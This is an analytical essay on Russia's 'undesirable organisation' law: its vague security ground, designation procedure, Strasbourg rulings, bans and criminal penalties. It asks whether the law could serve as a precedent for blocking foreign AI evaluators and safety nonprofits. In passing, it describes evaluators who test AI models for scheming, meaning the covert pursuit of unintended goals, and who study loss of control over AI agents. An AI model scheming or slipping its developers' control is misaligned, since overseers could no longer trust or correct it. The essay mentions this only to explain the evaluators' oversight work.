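# Russia's "undesirable organisation" law as a precedent for blocking foreign AI evaluators and safety nonprofits

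## The Russian law, AI evaluators and the argument that links them

Under Russian law, an "undesirable organisation" is a foreign or international body that the Prosecutor General has banned as a threat to the country's constitutional order, defence or state security. Federal Law 129-FZ created this power on 23 May 2015 by amending 272-FZ, a 2012 sanctions law that Russia had passed in response to the US Magnitsky Act. No court takes part in the decision. The European Court of Human Rights described the procedure in *Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024). The Prosecutor General's Office makes the designation after consulting the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Justice enters the name in a register, and bans then apply automatically to the body's offices, projects, bank accounts and publications in Russia. Russians who take part in its activities risk a fine the first time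 and prison the second. Parliament has repeatedly widened the law. According to a chronology by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), it added election interference to the grounds for designation in 2018, banned Russians from taking part abroad in 2021, and in August 2024 extended the law to bodies that have foreign state agencies among their founders or participants. The first name on the register, in July 2015, was the National Endowment for Democracy, a US grant-maker, and by 27 November 2026 the register listed 443 organisations.

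"Foreign agent" is a separate, milder status, created in 2012, three years before the undesirable-organisation law. It first applied to non-commercial organisations that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity". Later laws added media outlets and individuals, and since 2022, according to ICNL, the authorities have been able to apply the label to almost anyone. A foreign agent has to label what it publishes, file burdensome reports and obey a growing list of prohibitions, including a ban since April 2025 on educational activities of any kind. But unlike an undesirable organisation, whose legal treatment ICNL equates with that of a terrorist group, it may continue to exist and people may still work with it. Prosecutors also use the two statuses together. When they banned the Association of Schools of Political Studies, a French association, in December 2020, one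 of their reasons was that its Russian member was already on the foreign-agent register. The Strasbourg court has ruled against both regimes. Its press notice on the foreign-agent law, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), describes the law's purpose as punishment and intimidation rather than transparency.

Organisations that test AI systems or campaign for AI safety are less obvious targets for a power like this than foundations and election monitors, and most are only a few years old. But like those groups, they publish findings that a government may not want to hear and often work across borders.

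### Who tests AI systems, and why outsiders do it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, usually with a particular harm in mind. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's state testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes the main methods. The cheapest is a large set of questions that another model grades automatically. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a job, such as finding a "flag" they have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. "Uplift" studies compare people who use the model with people who use, for example, an ordinary internet search. An automated round takes one to two weeks from start to report, while full red teaming can take several weeks.

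Developers run tests like these themselves. The main argument for outside testers is that developers have a conflict of interest. An independent tester can check a company's claims, examine risks the company would rather ignore, and find weaknesses in its safeguards. The institute says the science is not yet developed enough for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments today rest on public information and public products. They propose going much further, with audits that verify a developer's safety and security claims using access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Financial auditors already work in roughly this way. Such access also gives governments their best reason to care who the auditor is, since anyone who can inspect a company's secrets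 could leak them.

For now, evaluators see what companies choose to show them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get.

There are several kinds of AI evaluator. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), was also a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation,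 a for-profit company with a public mission, and that it would build products for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). That makes it a commercial evaluator, like EquiStamp, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks.

Governments also run AI institutes. Britain's began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The American one, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. That leaves more of the public record to private and foreign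 testers.

Russia's law on undesirable organisations may now reach state institutes as well as NGOs. The EU's asylum agency (EUAA), in *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, describes the 2024 amendment as covering any organisation whose founders or stakeholders are foreign state bodies. ICNL reads the amendment as still excluding bodies that are themselves part of a government, which would exempt a unit inside a ministry. In January 2025, however, Russia added the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US government agency, to the register.

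Finally, there are safety nonprofits that may never test a model. Some fund evaluators. Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund both helped to pay for METR. A government annoyed by an evaluator's findings could target its funders instead, and might find that easier. Other nonprofits campaign, like the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

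### Three meanings of "precedent"

Russia's law is not a precedent in the sense lawyers usually mean, a decision that later courts have to follow. It binds nobody abroad, and in June 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. The court held that the designations it examined were not "prescribed by law" because the rule was too vague for anyone to foresee its effects and had too few safeguards against arbitrary use. The ruling could do little for the organisations inside Russia, because Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 and stopped enforcing the court's judgments.

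A law can also serve as a model for legislators elsewhere, who may copy its wording or its procedure, such as having a prosecutor designate organisations and a ministry keep the list. Showing that this happened requires a matching clause or a sponsor who admits where the idea came from, since two governments with similar worries may write similar laws independently.

A precedent can also be a demonstration. Officials who have never read 129-FZ may still notice that a large state banned hundreds of foreign bodies, including Greenpeace and Amnesty International, and withstood the consequences. This sense of precedent is probably the most important for AI, and it is the hardest to test, because consequences that one government can accept may be unacceptable to another. Russia was already under heavy sanctions and out of the Council of Europe when it made most of its designations, so another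 quarrel over a foundation did it little further harm. A country courting foreign investment in its AI industry has more to lose. If a state already held equivalent powers before 2015, Russia served only as a demonstration, not as a legal model.

### The argument in five premises

The argument from Russia to AI runs like this:

1. *A ground that names an aim and no conduct can reach any foreign body whose findings a government dislikes.* Russian prosecutors have to assert a threat to state security. They do not have to point to a forbidden act. (The 2018 amendment on elections added an example and left the general ground as open as before.) When they banned the Free Russia Foundation, a group with offices in Washington, in 2019, their reasons included reports it had written about Russian cyberattacks.

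2. *The bans that follow cut the body off from money, partners and audience, and courts do not restore them.* The UN's Special Rapporteur on Russia, Mariana Katzarova, reported in 2023 that in eight years no organisation had come off the list or successfully challenged its designation.

3. *Other states have copied the law or hold powers with the same effect.* Without this premise the argument is about Russia alone, and the companies that METR has worked with (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) are American. A Russian ban would hardly trouble it. An American ban on a foreign evaluator would be another matter.

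4. *AI evaluators and safety nonprofits depend on what those powers can cut.* METR is a fair example. Britain's AI Security Institute is both a donor and a partner, the European AI Office pays it for technical help, and the developers supply the access. Each of those ties is a form of funding or cooperation that a Russian-style ban would make illegal in the country that imposed it.

5. *Their differences from election monitors do not remove the exposure.* Election monitors are the nearest earlier case, as outsiders who publish a judgement on something in which a government has a stake. But AI evaluators mostly test private companies' products, often by invitation, and some of them see trade secrets. An invitation from a powerful company may protect an evaluator. Access to secrets probably does the opposite.

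If all five premises hold, a government could shut out foreign evaluators and safety groups by declaring them a security threat. The premises don't establish whether any government will, which depends on its motives and what it would lose by doing so.

The argument also does not assume bad faith. A government may have sound reasons to keep a foreign team away from the internal workings of a model that can break into computer systems. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts and an early critic of the Russian law, fully accepted that states may monitor NGOs on their territory. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission says Russian law on undesirable activities of foreign NGOs* (2016) gives its conditions for an acceptable ban, which include concrete criteria, a decision by a judge, detailed reasons, an appeal that can suspend the measure, and a response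 in proportion to the threat. Premise 1 concerns a ground for a ban that has none of these safeguards and whose brief wording covers both real threats and pretexts.

### Has any state done this?

A search on 5 December 2026 found no state that had designated a foreign organisation because of its AI safety work, though some cases come close.

The closest case in Russia is the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank banned in September 2025. According to The New Times' *The Prosecutor General's Office declared the analytical center RUSI* (2025), prosecutors said its members discussed the tactics of Russian military and intelligence operations and tried to undermine the economy. Eight months later RUSI published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), on how to give outside evaluators secure access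 to AI models. So a banned organisation does AI safety work, but Russia did not ban it for that. Yale and Stanford are also on the register, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from both, but universities do so many things that the overlap is not evidence of motive. Still, the bans apply to an organisation whatever the topic of its work, so someone in Russia who shared RUSI's paper on AI evaluators would risk the same fine as someone who shared its work on the war.

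US politicians have targeted foreign-linked AI groups directly, but with a much weaker legal power than Russia's law. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look at a British AI governance nonprofit under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who act for a foreign principal to register and disclose their dealings. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) accuses such foreign organisations of influencing American AI policy without complying with FARA. In the letter, which the committee also published, Cruz objected to a San Francisco conference on AI safety evaluations that Britain's institute was leading. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) released a broader request, asking the department to investigate foreign-linked groups that break disclosure rules and to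 check whether AI advocacy was hiding money from adversarial governments.

Both were requests, and FARA is a registration law, closer to Russia's foreign-agent status than to a ban. In September 2026 the Justice Department went further and publicly warned that people who advance a foreign power's goals in "any public activity" must notify the government or risk prosecution. The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connects the warning to President Trump's posts from two days earlier, which blamed China for opposition to AI. That connection is an inference from timing, as the warning mentions no particular protests. Klippenstein is also writing about opponents of data centres, not evaluators.

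However, Apollo Research, which started in London, said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it would open a Washington office that June because the US government had become much more interested in its work.

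## The legal ground: a threat to the constitutional order, defence or state security

The main ground on which Russian prosecutors can ban a foreign or international non-governmental organisation is that its activities "threaten the foundation of the constitutional order" of Russia, "the country's defense capability, or the security of the state". This wording comes from the English translation used in *Opinion on Federal Law of 23 May 2015 #129-FZ* (McBride, 2015), a review for the Council of Europe's Expert Council on NGO Law. The statute defines none of these terms, and prosecutors don't have to show that the organisation intended or caused harm.

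The authorities also don't have to show that an organisation was active inside Russia, and they increasingly use the law against critics abroad. *Russia targets record numbers of exiles* (Servettaz, 2026) reports that Russia blacklisted a democracy group in Geneva in June 2026. *Russia Designates Opposition Delegation at PACE as ‘Undesirable’* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the Justice Ministry added an anti-war group at the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly to its list in October.

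The wording comes from Article 55(3) of the Russian constitution, which allows federal laws to limit rights as far as necessary to protect, among other things, the constitutional order, defence and state security. A law that restricts rights for these purposes still has to specify what people may not do. Parliament didn't specify this in the law on undesirable organisations, and instead gave prosecutors the list of purposes as if it were a list of offences. Russia's human rights ombudsman objected to this in May 2015. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on federal law no. 129-fz on amending certain legislative acts* (2016), the ombudsman wrote that such phrases only indicate the "final aim" of a regulation and need more detail before officials can base a particular restriction on them.

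Parliament has since named some conduct as grounds for a ban, but only to widen the law. A 2021 amendment, which followed one on elections in 2018, lets prosecutors ban an organisation for acting as a financial go-between for one already on the register, even if it poses no threat itself, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *An undesirable cudgel* (2024).

The law's scope was also unclear at first, because nobody had defined "non-governmental". Aleksandr Tarnavsky, a member of parliament who co-wrote the bill, said in Meduza's *‘Pure pragmatism—nothing personal’* (2015) that commercial companies were "exactly who we had in mind". A year later, officials in Moscow assured a delegation from the Venice Commission that the Justice Ministry had no power to put a company on the list. Under a similar law, a commercial AI evaluator such as Apollo Research could be covered or exempt depending on how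 "non-governmental" was defined.

### How prosecutors designate an organisation

The procedure has four steps:

1. The Prosecutor General or a deputy decides that an organisation's activities are a threat. Kondrashev (2024), in *The Institute of “Undesirable organizations” in Russia*, points out that the law has no rules on who may start a case, which officials should examine it or how long they may take.
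2. The prosecutors obtain the Foreign Ministry's agreement. The law does not set out what form this should take, or what the ministry has to check first.
3. The prosecutors send their decision to the Justice Ministry, which updates its register within ten working days.
4. The Justice Ministry publishes the name on its website and in a national newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. The bans start on the day of publication.

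The law does not require prosecutors to warn an organisation before it is banned, though officials told the Venice Commission's delegation that they could. The commission concluded that an organisation could learn of its ban only by watching the ministry's website or the newspaper. McBride saw no urgency that would justify omitting a hearing, since an organisation might have worked in Russia for years without objection from the authorities.

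Prosecutors also don't have to explain their decisions. The Justice Ministry publishes the names of banned organisations without reasons, and an organisation that wants them has to ask the prosecutors. The public usually gets little more than the words of the statute, which would fit any organisation on the register. When prosecutors banned the news site Meduza in January 2023, they said its activities were "a threat to the foundation of the constitutional order and security" of Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slaps Independent Media Outlet Meduza With 'Undesirable' Label* (2023).

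### Four designations and the reasons behind them

Lawsuits by four organisations made the prosecutors' reasons public. The table draws on the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024).

| Organisation and date of designation | Threat that prosecutors alleged | Activities they gave as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free Russia Foundation (US), 27 June 2019 | Interfering in Russia's affairs, discrediting its leaders and preparing public opinion for a change of government | Reports that criticised Russia and supported sanctions; discussions on democracy; a campaign to free political prisoners; training for activists in Georgia and Ukraine |
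| Ukrainian World Congress (Canada), 11 July 2019 | "Anti-Russian activities" | Calls to return Crimea to Ukraine, arm Ukraine and stop the Nord Stream 2 pipeline; speeches at European institutions; a "Red Card for Putin" campaign during the football World Cup |
| Association of Schools of Political Studies (France), 22 December 2020 | Interfering in internal affairs and endangering the constitutional order, because its alumni favoured the "European model of democracy" | Seminars on free speech, the rule of law and civil society, at which speakers criticised Russian policy |
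| Society for the Freedom of Information (Czech Republic), 26 June 2021 | Undermining confidence in politics and the courts, and encouraging opposition to lawful state actions | A rating of how open public bodies were; online access to Soviet secret-service archives; a video against constitutional amendments; advice to NGOs on the foreign-agent rules |

The Free Russia Foundation's case is the best documented. The foundation briefs American policymakers on Russia and helps recent emigrants, and prosecutors objected that former US State Department staff sat on its board. On 24 May 2019, about a month before the ban, the Foreign Ministry sent the prosecutors a letter that later surfaced during the lawsuit. The ministry called the foundation a "Russophobic platform" but admitted that it lacked the information to describe the foundation's activities as a threat to the constitutional order, defence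 or security. It did not object to a ban if "other competent authorities possessed such information".

Five days later the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, reported that the foundation was a threat, so the letter doesn't prove that the Russian state had no information. But the ministry whose agreement the law requires was willing to agree without knowing the evidence. Tarnavsky had presented that agreement as an important check on the prosecutors, who could "go no further" without it.

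The Tverskoy District Court in Moscow dismissed the foundation's claim in December 2019. The judge repeated the opening of the prosecutors' decision, called the decision "adequately reasoned" and cited the FSB's conclusion, but did not mention the letter. The foundation based its appeal on the letter, and the Moscow City Court upheld the ruling without addressing that argument. Two more courts rejected the foundation's appeals, the last being the Supreme Court in February 2021.

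A link to defence is easier to see in the case of the Ukrainian World Congress, an umbrella body for Ukrainian communities abroad, because it wants other countries to send lethal weapons to Ukraine, with which Russia is in conflict. But the prosecutors also complained about a football campaign and about the use of Russian in Ukrainian cultural life, and they never had to say which complaint would have justified a ban. The district court adopted their reasoning. A magistrate in Omsk also fined the congress's Russian representative, partly for representing it in court.

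In consenting to the ban on the Association of Schools of Political Studies, the Foreign Ministry said that a ban would not conflict with Russia's foreign policy objectives, not that the association was a threat. The judge treated a guest speaker's praise for protests in Russia and neighbouring countries as evidence that the association was training activists to break the rules on demonstrations and resist the police. The judge also relied on an alleged call for Chechnya to secede, without identifying who had made it.

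Of the four organisations, the Society for the Freedom of Information most resembles an AI evaluator. Prosecutors attributed to it the work of two groups in Russia, one of which had rated public bodies on their openness. They treated this work as damaging to public confidence in the state. An evaluator that published a poor score for an AI system used by a government would be doing something similar. The society, like the Association of Schools of Political Studies, could read the decision against it only after suing. All four organisations lost at every level up to the Supreme Court.

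### Aims instead of conduct

The Strasbourg court decided these cases on the "prescribed by law" test, the first that any restriction must pass under the European Convention on Human Rights. Prosecutors had objected to the four organisations' ties with foreign officials and blacklisted bodies, critical reports, campaigning abroad and help for opposition activists. The court found that the Russian authorities had produced no evidence that any of this was illegal. Russian law did not forbid an organisation to employ a former foreign official or write a hostile report. The authorities had also not accused any of the four of inciting violence or interfering with the integrity of elections.

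The court held that the wording of the security ground "identifies the legitimate aims of the regulation" but does not specify the conduct that could lead to a designation. A food-safety law, for example, aims to protect public health, and the conduct it forbids might be selling meat that has been above a certain temperature. If the law said only that butchers must not threaten public health, a butcher would have to guess what the inspector had in mind. Similarly, the Free Russia Foundation could have studied the statute closely and still not have known that reports on cyberattacks would count against it.

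The court also objected that the four organisations had no chance to answer the allegations before the bans took effect. When the organisations did get to court, review became "a procedural formality". Without a definition of misconduct, the judges reviewing the bans had no standard for deciding whether prosecutors had used their discretion reasonably, so they checked only that prosecutors had not exceeded that discretion.

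This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about AI, at least for Russia. The legal ground is not limited to organisations that work on particular subjects, and prosecutors have already used it against organisations mainly for publishing unwelcome findings.

Because the designations had already failed the "prescribed by law" test, the court did not decide whether they served a real security purpose or whether security was a pretext. It also heard only one side, since Russia sent no written observations and the Ukrainian and Czech governments intervened to criticise the law.

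The Venice Commission had reached the same conclusion about the wording in 2016, after hearing the Russian side in Moscow. It found that without specific criteria for misconduct the law did not meet the Convention's requirement of legality. It also quoted the Russian ombudsman's view that the law presupposed arbitrary decisions rather than merely leaving room for them. RFE/RL's *Venice Commission Repeats Criticism Of Russia's 'Foreign Agent' Laws After Memorial Closure* reports that in December 2021, after Russia's Supreme Court ordered the human rights group Memorial to close, the commission again criticised the "vague and overly broad terminology" of the laws on foreign agents and undesirable organisations.

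McBride was more cautious. He accepted that protecting the constitutional order, defence and state security are legitimate aims for restricting rights, and he thought that a designation, apart from its consequences, would not necessarily breach European standards. For him, much depended on whether prosecutors could support each decision with more than suspicion and show a clear causal link between specific activities and a specific threat. The four decisions do badly by that standard, because they list what the organisations said or organised and assert, with little support, that it was dangerous. McBride had doubted from the start that Russian courts could correct such decisions, because the legal grounds were so broad.

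McBride also questioned why the law applied only to foreign and international bodies, since a country's own citizens are just as likely to threaten its security. In 2009 the Strasbourg court had ruled against Britain for detaining foreign terrorism suspects without charge while British suspects who posed a similar danger remained free. He accepted that there might be a good reason to treat foreign organisations differently, but he had not seen one.

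### How Russia defends the law

The official justification is that foreign influence is itself the danger. The explanatory note, quoted by Kondrashev, described the bill as a more effective way to obstruct foreign bodies that endanger state security, contribute to ethnic and religious tension or create a threat of "colour revolutions", the usual Russian term for the popular uprisings that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. The bill's other author, Anton Ishchenko, spoke of "a possible threat from outside" and said that no foreign organisation should be able to hand out weapons, as he claimed had happened in Ukraine.

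Yury Chaika, then Prosecutor General, made the same argument to parliament in June 2016. He said the five organisations already on the list had worked to discredit the authorities and had financed the planning of protests, according to The Moscow Times' *Five Foreign Organizations Declared 'Undesirable' in Russia This Year* (2016). The Kremlin maintained that the law curbed foreign influence, not democracy.

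Some of these claims are stronger than others. Any government would want to stop a foreign group from arming people on its territory, and a statute could ban that in a few words. Foreign funding of protests is more debatable as a threat, though many people outside Russia would share the concern. But almost any critical report discredits somebody, so a law that treats discrediting as a security threat covers most of what watchdogs do. The authorities also said they needed the law to fight international terrorism. The applicants in Strasbourg replied that the published register conspicuously omitted groups that promote violence.

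Tarnavsky gave a different explanation, telling Meduza that the law was a response to Western sanctions. He said the United States had closed its market to the arms maker Kalashnikov, the European Union had acted against Russian oil and financial firms, and Russia wanted the same tool. He said Western governments also put names on their lists by executive decision and leave the companies to appeal to a court afterwards ("We demand parity"). He compared the law to a weapon that hangs on the wall and is never fired, and hoped that nobody would end up on the register. But when Meduza asked about exemptions, he said there would be none for groups that reported Russian troops in Ukraine or counted votes independently.

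The law might also be defended on grounds of sovereignty. Kondrashev traces the word "undesirable" to *persona non grata*, the status that lets a host country send a diplomat home. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the host does not have to give reasons. By analogy, a state might not have to justify itself to a foreign foundation either. McBride accepted part of this argument, agreeing that a state can restrict what foreign organisations do on its territory. Kondrashev rejects the comparison because expulsion applies to one person and ends when that person leaves, whereas designating an organisation exposes Russians who keep working with it to prosecution.

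Some Russian legal scholars accept the security case. Kondrashev cites a 2019 article by T. V. Obukhova, in a journal of the Interior Ministry's university in St Petersburg, for the view that the content of the listed organisations' work makes them a threat. The examples include attempts to exert a "destructive influence" on state bodies and officials, and informational pressure on the public. These examples come closer to describing conduct than the statute does, but lobbying and publishing would both fit them. Kondrashev, who teaches at a Russian university, concludes that the law is politically motivated and unconstitutional.

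The officials who met the Venice Commission's delegation defended the law on legal grounds. They said that a threat had to be real and that prosecutors needed evidence good enough to use in court. They also said that the Constitutional Court had already clarified the terms in Article 55(3) of the constitution, and that Article 13(5) gave further detail by banning associations that aim to change the constitutional order by force, create armed units or stir up ethnic and religious conflict. According to the officials, an organisation could always go to court under Article 46(2), where a judge could examine the reasons for the designation as well as the procedure, and suspend the ban in the meantime.

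Prosecutors could have answered much of the criticism by keeping to Article 13(5), although that article also lists undermining state security without defining it. But the four decisions that reached Strasbourg rest mostly on peaceful advocacy. Supporters of the bill had promised court review when they dismissed an opposition deputy's complaint about the missing criteria. The four organisations sought that review, and the Strasbourg court found no sign that any Russian judge had examined the grounds rigorously. Otkrytaya Rossiya (Open Russia), a British-registered organisation, had also argued in the same district court that prosecutors had not substantiated the threat, and it lost as well.

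### Could the wording have been more precise?

Tarnavsky said that the drafters first tried to list activities but found "too many variations", so they chose broad wording and made the Prosecutor General and the foreign minister personally accountable for its use. Legislators in other countries face the same problem, because a list of known threats goes out of date and a hostile government can read it and work around it.

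The Strasbourg court accepts open-ended wording up to a point. In *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002), a deportation case that McBride quotes, it held that a national security law does not have to list all dangerous conduct in detail, because some threats are hard to define in advance. But it required an independent body that could examine the evidence and reject an unfounded claim. So the Russian law's open-ended wording would not have been enough to condemn it if the courts had been able to control how prosecutors used the law.

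The wording makes it much harder for courts to review a designation. A judge can ask for evidence that an organisation supplied weapons, but has little to go on except the opinion of the security services when deciding whether it threatens the constitutional order. In the Free Russia Foundation's case, that opinion was enough. A designation also affects more people than a deportation does. It can make criminals of many people who had no part in the activities that prompted it, so more people need to be able to foresee it.

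The drafters also had options between a complete list and no list. They could have tied the ground to security offences already in the criminal code, as the Venice Commission later recommended, or given examples of the acts they had in mind. Ishchenko's worry about weapons would have been an obvious example.

Better wording might not have saved the four organisations. McBride thought the law's compatibility with European standards depended in many respects more on how officials applied it than on its content. Courts that copy the prosecutors' reasoning could do so under a precise statute too. A ground as vague as Russia's would be less dangerous in a country where judges ask for the evidence and are willing to overturn a ban.

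## The bans that follow: money, banking, publication and cooperation

The same bans apply to every organisation on the register. Prosecutors can't choose a lighter restriction for a lesser threat, such as closing an office but leaving a bank account open. The second premise of the argument about AI is that these bans cut an organisation off from its money, partners and audience. They do this very thoroughly inside Russia, but they affect the organisation much less elsewhere, and most of the harm there falls on Russians who deal with it.

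### Offices, projects, publications and travel

A designated organisation has to close its Russian offices and can't open new ones or run projects in the country. It also can't set up or join a Russian company, according to *Amendments regarding liability for participating in activities of undesirable foreign organisations*, a summer 2024 briefing for businesses by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group.

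The publication ban covers everything the organisation issues, on any subject. Nobody may distribute its material in Russia, in print or online, or produce or store it for distribution. The authorities also block its website. After prosecutors banned the Association of Schools of Political Studies, the telecoms regulator blocked its site and asked Twitter to take down its account, but Twitter did not. Evaluators and human rights groups mainly publish reports, so this ban may harm them more than losing an office would.

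Border officials can refuse entry to any foreigner who takes part in a designated organisation's activities. McBride pointed out that this rule treats someone who went to one meeting out of interest the same as someone who runs the organisation. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't require states to admit foreigners. But if Russia barred a lawfully resident foreigner from returning from a trip abroad, the Strasbourg court would treat that as an expulsion, and the person would be entitled to know the basic facts behind the decision and to have it reviewed.

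McBride expected the court to accept the closure of offices and projects if prosecutors had good evidence of a threat. He thought the publication ban was indefensible even then, because it applies whatever the material contains. He cited as a precedent *Ekin Association v. France* (2001), in which the court ruled against a French law that let the interior minister ban publications of foreign origin. A ban on material clearly linked to the threat would probably have been acceptable.

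### Money and banks

If a Russian charity tries to pay a membership fee to a designated network abroad, its bank must refuse, because financial firms may not carry out any transaction in money or property to which a designated organisation is a party. The bank must then report the refusal to the government agency that monitors money laundering and terrorist financing, which passes the report to the Justice Ministry and the Prosecutor General's Office.

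McBride did not object to the reporting, but he thought the refusal rule contradicted another part of the same sanctions law, which lets a suspended organisation use its accounts to pay wages, taxes, fines and compensation. If banks must refuse every transaction, the exemption is useless, and staff and suppliers may never receive what the organisation owes them.

Sending the money through a foreign payment service would put the service at risk, since prosecutors can designate financial intermediaries too. Donating to a designated organisation, raising money for it or providing it with financial services is a crime even on a first offence. Izvestia's *Житель Подмосковья стал фигурантом дела о финансировании нежелательной организации* reports a June 2024 case in which investigators suspected a man from Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow, of collecting 17 million roubles for AllatRa, a designated organisation.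 The FSB supplied the material for the case.

Pepeliaev Group advised companies to check current and potential business partners for "signs of an undesirable organisation" and to stop punishable dealings with any that turned out to be one. A cautious company might well drop a foreign partner that prosecutors have never mentioned.

### From a fine to prison

Taking part in a designated organisation's activities is at first an administrative offence under Article 20.33 of the Code of Administrative Offences. Individuals are fined 5,000 to 15,000 roubles (€51 to €154 at October 2025 rates), officials up to 50,000 and organisations up to 100,000. These amounts have not changed since 2015, and many people can afford them. The greater danger is criminal prosecution, because taking part again after one fine is a crime under Article 284.1 of the Criminal Code.

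| Conduct | When it becomes a crime | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | After one earlier fine | 4 years |
| Donating, raising money or providing financial services | The first time | 5 years |
| Organising or leading the activities | The first time | 6 years |

Under the original law, prosecutors could bring criminal charges only against someone who had already been fined twice within a year. Organisers and ordinary participants faced the same sentence of two to six years in prison. Parliament rewrote the article in June 2021, as Meduza's *Russian State Duma strengthens liability for involvement in ‘undesirable organizations’* (2021) reports. It lowered the maximum sentence for ordinary participants but made them easier to prosecute, and it let prosecutors charge leaders and donors without any earlier fine. Human Rights Watch's *New ‘Undesirables’ Law Expands Activists’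 Danger Zone* warned that activists who already had a conviction, some for a single repost, would be easy targets for new criminal cases.

The maximum sentence for financing an undesirable organisation is almost certainly five years. The EUAA gives that figure, citing the Criminal Code as in force from September 2025, and Meduza reported a range of one to five years. The Strasbourg judgment gives the maximum as four.

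The Criminal Code exempts from liability people who voluntarily stop taking part, if they have committed no other crime. McBride noted that this helps only those who know that a designated organisation is involved. Someone who attends a conference with several hosts may not realise that one of them is on the register.

Neither code defines taking part. Vasily Piskarev, the member of parliament behind the 2024 amendments, said it meant distributing, publishing or storing an organisation's materials (including its logo), announcing its activities, and running its websites or social media groups. Courts have interpreted it even more broadly.

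### Wider bans since 2021

The 2015 law applied to activities on Russian territory, so a Russian could still go to a designated organisation's seminar in Berlin. In 2021 Russia banned its citizens from taking part in such organisations' activities abroad as well. The ban also covers Russian organisations and stateless people who live permanently in Russia.

The 2024 amendment removed the word "non-governmental" from the law so that it would cover bodies founded by foreign states. It exempted intergovernmental organisations to which Russia belongs. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, said that parliament had to close the gap "to rule out any interference in our country's internal affairs".

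Removing that word also appears to settle the old question of whether the law covers companies. In the second half of 2025, Russia blacklisted GSC Game World, the Kyiv studio that makes the S.T.A.L.K.E.R. video games. Prosecutors accused it of sending around $17 million to a Ukrainian military aid fund in 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Articles with tag "Undesirable"*. Russia was at war with Ukraine, so this is a much more obvious security complaint than most. But the listing means that a commercial evaluator such as Apollo Research could not rely on being a company to protect it from a law like Russia's current one.

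The latest changes target Russians who live abroad. Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026) describes a June 2026 law that freezes a person's property in Russia after they are charged with certain administrative offences, including participation in an undesirable organisation. The freeze lasts until the person pays the fine or the authorities drop the case. Lawmakers planned for the law to take effect on 1 September, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian lawmakers advance bill to punish citizens abroad* (2026).

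A second law, which parliament passed in July and Human Rights Watch dates to 4 August, goes much further. It applies to emigrants with a conviction whom the authorities regard as evading punishment. The Justice Ministry keeps a register of them. *Russia* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW, explains that they lose the use of their Russian bank accounts and the right to manage or inherit property in Russia, and that nobody there may act for them under a power of attorney. Consulates won't renew their passports. So an emigrant who ignores a 5,000-rouble fine for sharing an article could lose the use of a flat in Moscow and end up without valid papers. The head of a parliamentary committee said the aim was to make life abroad for "traitors" no better than prison.

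### What counts as taking part

The Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a Russian NGO that defends the rights and health of drug users, posted an article about pre-trial detention on its website in June 2011. The article linked to a campaign run by the Open Society Institute, part of the US grant-making network of the financier George Soros. Russia had no law on undesirable organisations at the time, and prosecutors did not designate the institute until December 2015. But in October 2017 a prosecutor in Moscow opened the page, found that the link still worked and charged the foundation with distributing the institute's materials. A magistrate fined it 50,000 roubles.

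On appeal the foundation argued that it could not have intended to break a law that did not yet exist, and that nothing required it to search its old pages each time prosecutors banned an organisation. The appeal court replied that the offence took place on the day the prosecutor looked at the page, because the link was then available to "an unlimited number of users". On that reasoning an organisation commits the offence again every day until it deletes the link. In 2019 a court fined another group, Young Journalists of the Altay Region, over a link to the institute that had been on its site since 1999 and no longer worked. One of the applicants in Strasbourg wrote software to search his old posts for mentions of newly designated organisations.

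The exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky had founded several organisations called Open Russia to promote democracy. In April 2017 prosecutors designated two that they identified as British. Their spokesperson told a radio station that day that the measure was aimed only at the British organisations and that prosecutors had "no issues" with the Russian movement of the same name. The movement had its governing body in Moscow and admitted only Russian citizens. Courts later convicted its members anyway, for sitting on its board, running its social media pages, reposting its videos and standing alone in the street with a placard.

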